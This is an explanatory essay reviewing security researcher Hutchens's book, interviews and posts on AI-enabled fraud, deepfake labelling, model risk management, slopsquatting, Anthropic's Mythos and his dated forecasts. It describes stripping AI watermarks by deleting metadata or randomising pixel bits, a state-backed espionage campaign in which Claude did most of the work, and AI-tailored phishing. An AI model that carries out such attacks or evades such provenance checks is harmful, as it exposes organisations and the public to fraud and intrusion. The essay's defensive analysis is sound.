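Hutchens thinks society is labelling the wrong content. He criticises the approach in which the maker of an AI model marks its output as artificial and a checker looks for the mark. An attacker can often remove the mark by deleting the metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. If the mark is hidden in the image itself, randomising the least significant bits may remove it. These are the last digits of the numbers that record each pixel's colour, so changing them makes no visible difference.

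Hutchens wants all content, including ordinary photographs, to be labelled with its origin. A forger would then gain nothing by removing the label, because unlabelled content would look suspicious.

Hutchens proposes that phones digitally sign each photo as they take it. Anyone could check the signature, and changing the photo afterwards would invalidate it. He models the proposal on website certificates. A website holds a secret key, and a trusted organisation called a certificate authority signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to the site's name. The browser checks the authority's signature and makes the site prove that it holds the secret key.

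Hutchens admits that keeping the key on a phone is a serious weakness, because an owner who managed to extract it could sign a fake as a genuine photo. A website's key, by contrast, stays on a server that outsiders cannot reach. Phone makers can store keys in a special chip that signs data without releasing the key, which makes extraction difficult but not impossible. Even a perfect chip would not stop someone from photographing a fake on a good screen, and the phone would give that photo a valid signature.

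The proposal was also less new than Hutchens made it sound. Content Credentials, an industry standard, already used signed certificates and covered ordinary photographs, and Leica released a camera that supported it in October 2023. Hutchens adds only the requirement that everyone take part, which he recognises is the hard part. A signature also helps only people who trust the signer. In Gabon, those who thought the government was hiding the president's death would not have believed a certificate from the president's office.

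### Regulation and international agreement

In the final chapter, *The Quest for Resolution*, Hutchens writes that if society ignores these risks, it will have been "complicit in our own demise". He told ITSPmagazine that individuals and businesses can do something, but that the scale of the problem calls for global partnerships.

He does not expect them to happen. On Barcode he said he had "very little faith", mainly because of the rivalry between the United States and China. Each government believes that AI will decide which country leads the world, and that its rival will not slow down for safety even if it does. Hutchens calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

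The AI race is a true prisoner's dilemma only if each government would keep racing even if it knew for certain that the other had stopped. A government that seriously feared losing control of AI might prefer to stop too, and would then mainly need proof that its rival had done so. Inspections could then make an agreement possible. Hutchens's pessimism therefore assumes that both governments will continue to fear each other more than they fear AI.

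Hutchens would like to see domestic regulation, but he expects little from it either, for the same reason. He puts most of his hope in the people who build the systems, though he admits that outsiders cannot tell how much of the companies' safety work is genuine. This conclusion is uncomfortable because it relies on the people with the most to gain from moving fast.

### Reviews

The academic website E-International Relations published the fullest assessment, Abdul Samad's *Review*, in March 2024. Samad found the book engaging and praised its simple explanations of technical ideas. He thought its most original point was that the "semblance of sentience" is the real threat, whether or not AI is actually sentient.

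His main criticism is that Hutchens considers only malicious uses and leaves out the good that language models could do in areas such as healthcare and education. That seems a little unfair, since the book's subtitle includes the word "weaponizing". The objection is stronger when applied to defence, because the damage from automated fraud will depend partly on whether banks and platforms use AI to detect it. On Barcode, Hutchens himself described promising defensive tools, including models that search criminal forums for relevant threats.

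A short May 2024 review on Terry Freedman's website, first printed in the British magazine *Teach Secondary*, calls the book "highly readable" and recommends its subject to teachers. According to the review, Hutchens sees individual responsibility as the key to security in the short term and offers warning signs such as distorted text and deformed hands in faked images. Such advice dates quickly because developers fix the faults people learn to look for. Neither reviewer examines the code or questions the argument about scale.

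## What does Hutchens advise companies, and how have the forecasts held up?

Hutchens expects little help from governments, and most of his practical advice is for companies. Much of it is conventional, and the most mundane parts have the broadest support. His forecasts were roughly right about AI that hacks, too cautious about open models and wrong about Taiwan.

### The job at Trace3

An innovation principal tries to work out which business technology will matter in the next few years. Hutchens told CyberArk in April 2024 that Trace3 partners with many venture capital firms and that its researchers track private investment to spot trends early. Its advisers then show customers new products, often for problems the customers did not know anyone had solved.

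Trace3 sells technology and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. Its chief executive, Joe Quaglia, said its AI business grew 122% in 2025 (Costelloe, 2026, *Trace3 Sees Strong Growth in Agentic AI*). This interest is a reason to look harder at Hutchens's recommendations to buy something, though it doesn't make his advice wrong.

### Treating AI as a model that can fail

Hutchens mainly recommends model risk management, the practice of testing and overseeing the models an organisation relies on. He told Barcode that the financial sector was far ahead of everyone else in this, and pointed to SR 11-7, guidance the US Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It describes two ways a model can cause harm: the model may be wrong, or people may use a sound model for something it does not suit.

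Under the guidance, a bank first asks whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose. It then monitors the model in use and compares its predictions with what happened. The people who check the model should not be the ones who built it, and they need enough authority to get it changed.

Credit models are well suited to this kind of testing, because a bank that predicts which borrowers will default finds out within a few years who did. Chatbots are harder to test, because many of their answers are never clearly shown to be right or wrong, and the supplier may change the model at short notice. But a company can still write a few hundred questions with known answers and run them again after every change.

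Hutchens sees the Federal Reserve's influence in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The voluntary framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. If the airline had followed the framework, it would have made someone responsible for the chatbot (govern), listed what customers might ask and what harm a wrong answer could do (map), and tested the answers against its fare rules (measure). If the chatbot had done badly on discounts, the airline would have sent those questions to a person (manage).

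Hutchens also wants companies to employ people specifically to manage AI risk. He told Barcode that they too often give the job to "Joe the IT guy", who already has three or four others. Dedicated staff would keep track of where the company uses AI and how reliable it is in each use, work out how each use could go wrong, and test for it. This makes sense for a bank or a hospital group. A small firm with one chatbot can't justify a new position, but it can decide who is responsible for the chatbot.

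Hutchens's rule of thumb for everyday use is that a model is "probably okay" if the user gives it some text and asks for a summary, but may well invent an answer to a factual question asked without any context. The rule is useful but slightly overstates the reliability of summaries, which also contain factual claims and sometimes omit or garble something important. However, the reader can check a summary against the original text.

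Few companies could afford to build a model on the scale of GPT-4, so to protect confidential data they usually have to choose between trusting a supplier's contract and running a smaller open model on their own machines, which keeps the data in-house. Hutchens thinks many tasks do not need the strongest model, and that large customers can negotiate better terms with suppliers.

### Staff training, Copilot and slopsquatting

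Hutchens told CyberArk that staff can no longer rely on bad spelling to recognise a scam. He said they should ask what a message is trying to achieve and whether they trust its source. Training should also teach them that a machine can now carry on a whole conversation or phone call. He wants companies to go back to basics too, because major breaches often begin with a simple oversight.

Hutchens's most original suggestion is to use a language model to check conversations with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's documents, for signs of an intruder. Someone who has broken into one employee's account could ask Copilot where the backups are, or how the finance department approves payments.

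This could catch an intruder early, since a salesperson rarely needs to know about backups. But IT staff ask about them all the time, and employees may object to an AI reading their conversations. Hutchens acknowledges that Copilot finds only documents the account could already open, so the first step is to restrict what each account can see.

Slopsquatting, the subject of Hutchens's CYBR.HAK.CAST episode, is a way to spread malicious code without a break-in. Programmers build software largely from free packages that they download by name from public registries, and AI coding tools sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices can register the missing package's name and upload the code there, and the next programmer who follows the same recommendation installs it.

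The attack depends on the tools repeating their mistakes, and *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) reports that they often do. The researchers tested 16 models and found that almost 20% of the recommended packages did not exist. When they ran a sample of the prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. Newer tools can look a package up before recommending it, but that doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. A company can protect itself better by letting programmers install only approved packages. Hutchens's rule about factual questions applies here too, because a package name in code is a factual claim.

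### Choosing AI products and using them well

Hutchens also writes for Trace3's blog, on subjects including quantum computing and AI agents that keep computer systems running. He published *Reasoning Models and the Future of AI Startups* in autumn 2024, shortly after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Several startups had built products that made older models do this, and OpenAI had now built it into its own model. Hutchens advises founders, investors and customers to ask whether a better general model will soon make a startup's product unnecessary.

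This is a good question, but Hutchens admits it is hard to answer. A product is probably safer if it relies on something a better model would still lack, such as access to a hospital's records. Hutchens expected a new generation of models every two to three years. GPT-5 fit that forecast, arriving 29 months after GPT-4, but GPT-6 followed less than a year and a half later, so a startup may have less time than he thought.

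The post also overstates the difficulty of o1's math test and understates the model's improvement. Hutchens wrote that o1 did 70% better than its predecessor on "PhD-level math problems" from the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI actually used a qualifying exam for the Olympiad, which is a contest for school students. The score rose from 13% to 83%, a gain of 70 percentage points that made it more than six times the old score.

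In *Stop the Slop*, written after September 2025, Hutchens discusses "workslop", AI-written work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. He warns that employees who let AI think for them gradually lose their expertise, colleagues waste time sorting through near-identical documents, and managers approve weak plans because the writing sounds confident.

Hutchens recommends that companies set clear standards for AI-assisted work, train staff to judge it, make a named person responsible for everything they produce with AI, supply tools suited to each task, and measure how much time goes into fixing bad output. He gives no evidence from Trace3's clients that these steps work. Making a named person responsible is the most convincing step, partly because it costs almost nothing. But Hutchens points out that AI can write faster than people can evaluate, so proper review will only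 be possible if employees produce less.

### Mythos and the "patch tsunami"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in important software and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Anthropic gave it to a limited number of companies rather than releasing it to the public, according to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Under the Project Glasswing programme, companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco used it to look for flaws in their own products.

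Hutchens responded that spring in *Mythos Changes Less Than You Think, and More Than You’re Ready For*. He argued that AI had already learned to hack autonomously and that Mythos mainly increased the scale. In the long run this should make software safer, because developers can find flaws before attackers do, but in the short run he expected a "patch tsunami", with software makers finding more flaws and publishing more patches (updates that repair them). Attackers compare the old and new versions to see what changed, use AI to build an attack on the flaw, and target companies that have not yet installed the patch.

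The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly argued that fixing the code does not solve the problem if companies are slow to install the fix.

Hutchens gave companies four priorities:

1. Install patches automatically.
2. Use AI to run penetration tests, since attackers will use it too.
3. Rank weaknesses by whether an attacker could really exploit them in the company's own network.
4. Use AI to check the software that the company writes itself, which Glasswing will not cover.

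People with nothing to sell support the first priority. Zach Lewis, who runs information security at a university in St. Louis, told Fortune (2026) that part of the answer was to patch known flaws and strictly limit what employees' accounts can do. The Isle of Man government's cyber security centre, CSC, also expected more flaws to be found and urged businesses to be disciplined about patching. But a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, so it is wise to test each update on a few machines first. The other three priorities are also reasonable, but they are the kind of thing a technology consultancy sells.

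Hutchens was wrong to call Mythos "purpose-built for cyber". Miessler (2026), in *Mythos is Just the New Normal*, pointed out that it is "not even a cyber model", and Anthropic also described it as general-purpose. The mistake weakens Hutchens's case, because if hacking skill comes with general ability, other developers will reach it without trying to, and keeping one model private gains little time. Hutchens had suggested on Barcode that hacking skill might emerge by itself as models grew, and in the post he predicted that such abilities would not stay exclusive forever. Glasswing makes the same assumption, since its goal, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, is for defenders to secure the most important systems before equivalent models are widely available.

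### The dated forecasts

The Barcode interview is undated, but in it Hutchens describes a Google paper on robots as just over a year old. He probably meant the December 2022 paper on RT-1, which would put the interview around the start of 2024. The ITSPmagazine interview about the book dates from late 2023.

| Forecast | Source | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated attackers as good as state-backed groups, possible in "two to three years’ time" | Barcode | 2026 to early 2027 | Close: AI has done most of the work in a state-backed campaign, under human direction |
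| Small open models "maybe a one to two year gap" behind the leaders | Barcode | No deadline | Too cautious about the best open models, which are some months behind |
| Capable robots among people "in the next year or so" | Barcode | About early 2025 | Missed the deadline |
| Convincing live video of a person who does not exist, "five years from now" | ITSPmagazine | Late 2028 | Still open |
| A Chinese invasion of Taiwan in "the next couple years" | Barcode | About early 2026 | Wrong |

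The forecast about attackers refers to advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that get into a network and stay there, often for months. Hutchens said only that automated ones "might" be possible, so the forecast was hard to prove wrong, but it was a good guess about timing. In April 2024 he told CyberArk that his own ChatGPT-driven prototype could already get into systems through simple weaknesses. He had not claimed this in the earlier interviews. He also said that GPT-5 or GPT-6 might be "highly powerful hacking machines".

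In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described a group, probably backed by the Chinese state, that had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few important decisions. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

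Mythos went further. According to Schneier on Security, it found flaws that thousands of developers had missed in software such as operating systems. That does not show that a model could also stay hidden in a network for months.

Hutchens also told CyberArk that people with no experience could now carry out attacks, and that attacks by ordinary criminals would rise sharply. Lewis, the university security chief, raised a similar worry about Mythos two years later, but that doesn't show whether attacks rose as Hutchens predicted.

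Criminals can also use open models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching for misuse. Hutchens underestimated how closely the best of these would follow the top laboratories' public models, though the laboratories keep stronger ones to themselves. But he was talking about much smaller systems, and suggested that a hacking model might run on a home computer about three years after the laboratories had one. The largest open models still need far more memory than a home computer has, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

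Hutchens's best example for video is a fraud in Hong Kong. He told CyberArk in April 2024 that an employee had sent out $25 million after a video call with several colleagues, all of whom were fake. (He described the company as based in Hong Kong, but it was the local office of Arup, a British engineering firm.) The case shows that fake video can already support a very large theft, but it does not fulfil the forecast, which was about a machine that listens and responds live. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance from existing recordings and added fake voices. Companies already sell animated video characters that can hold a live conversation, so the forecast looks plausible with two years to go. Meanwhile, companies can require staff to confirm any large payment by calling a number they already have.

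Hutchens was too optimistic about how quickly robots would improve. He reasoned, sensibly, that transformers could learn movements much as they learn words, and that the main obstacle was a shortage of recorded movements to train on. In 2025 humanoid robots were working in a few warehouses and car factories, mostly on narrow, repetitive tasks.

Hutchens's most definite forecast was that China would invade Taiwan. He called it his "one prediction for the next couple years", although he hoped to be wrong. He argued that China already wanted to take the island, and that an invasion would also cripple the American AI industry because over 90% of the powerful chips used to train AI came from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. He gave reasons why China might want to invade but left out most of the reasons not to. An invasion could lead to war with the United States, and it might well wreck the chip factories,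 which also depend on foreign machines and spare parts.

### Persuasion and fraud

Hutchens's central claim is that language models can manipulate people. A fraudster needs the victim to make only one mistake, so the manipulation can work even if the victim has second thoughts an hour later.

Hutchens did not try his later agents on real targets, but other researchers have tested AI-written phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 101 volunteers. When an AI system researched people online and wrote each of them a tailored email, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary bulk phishing. This supports Hutchens's argument that automation can make personal attacks cheap without making them less effective. However, clicking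 a link is a smaller step than giving away a password or changing a supplier's bank details, and the experiment did not test long conversations, which Hutchens's agents were built to hold.
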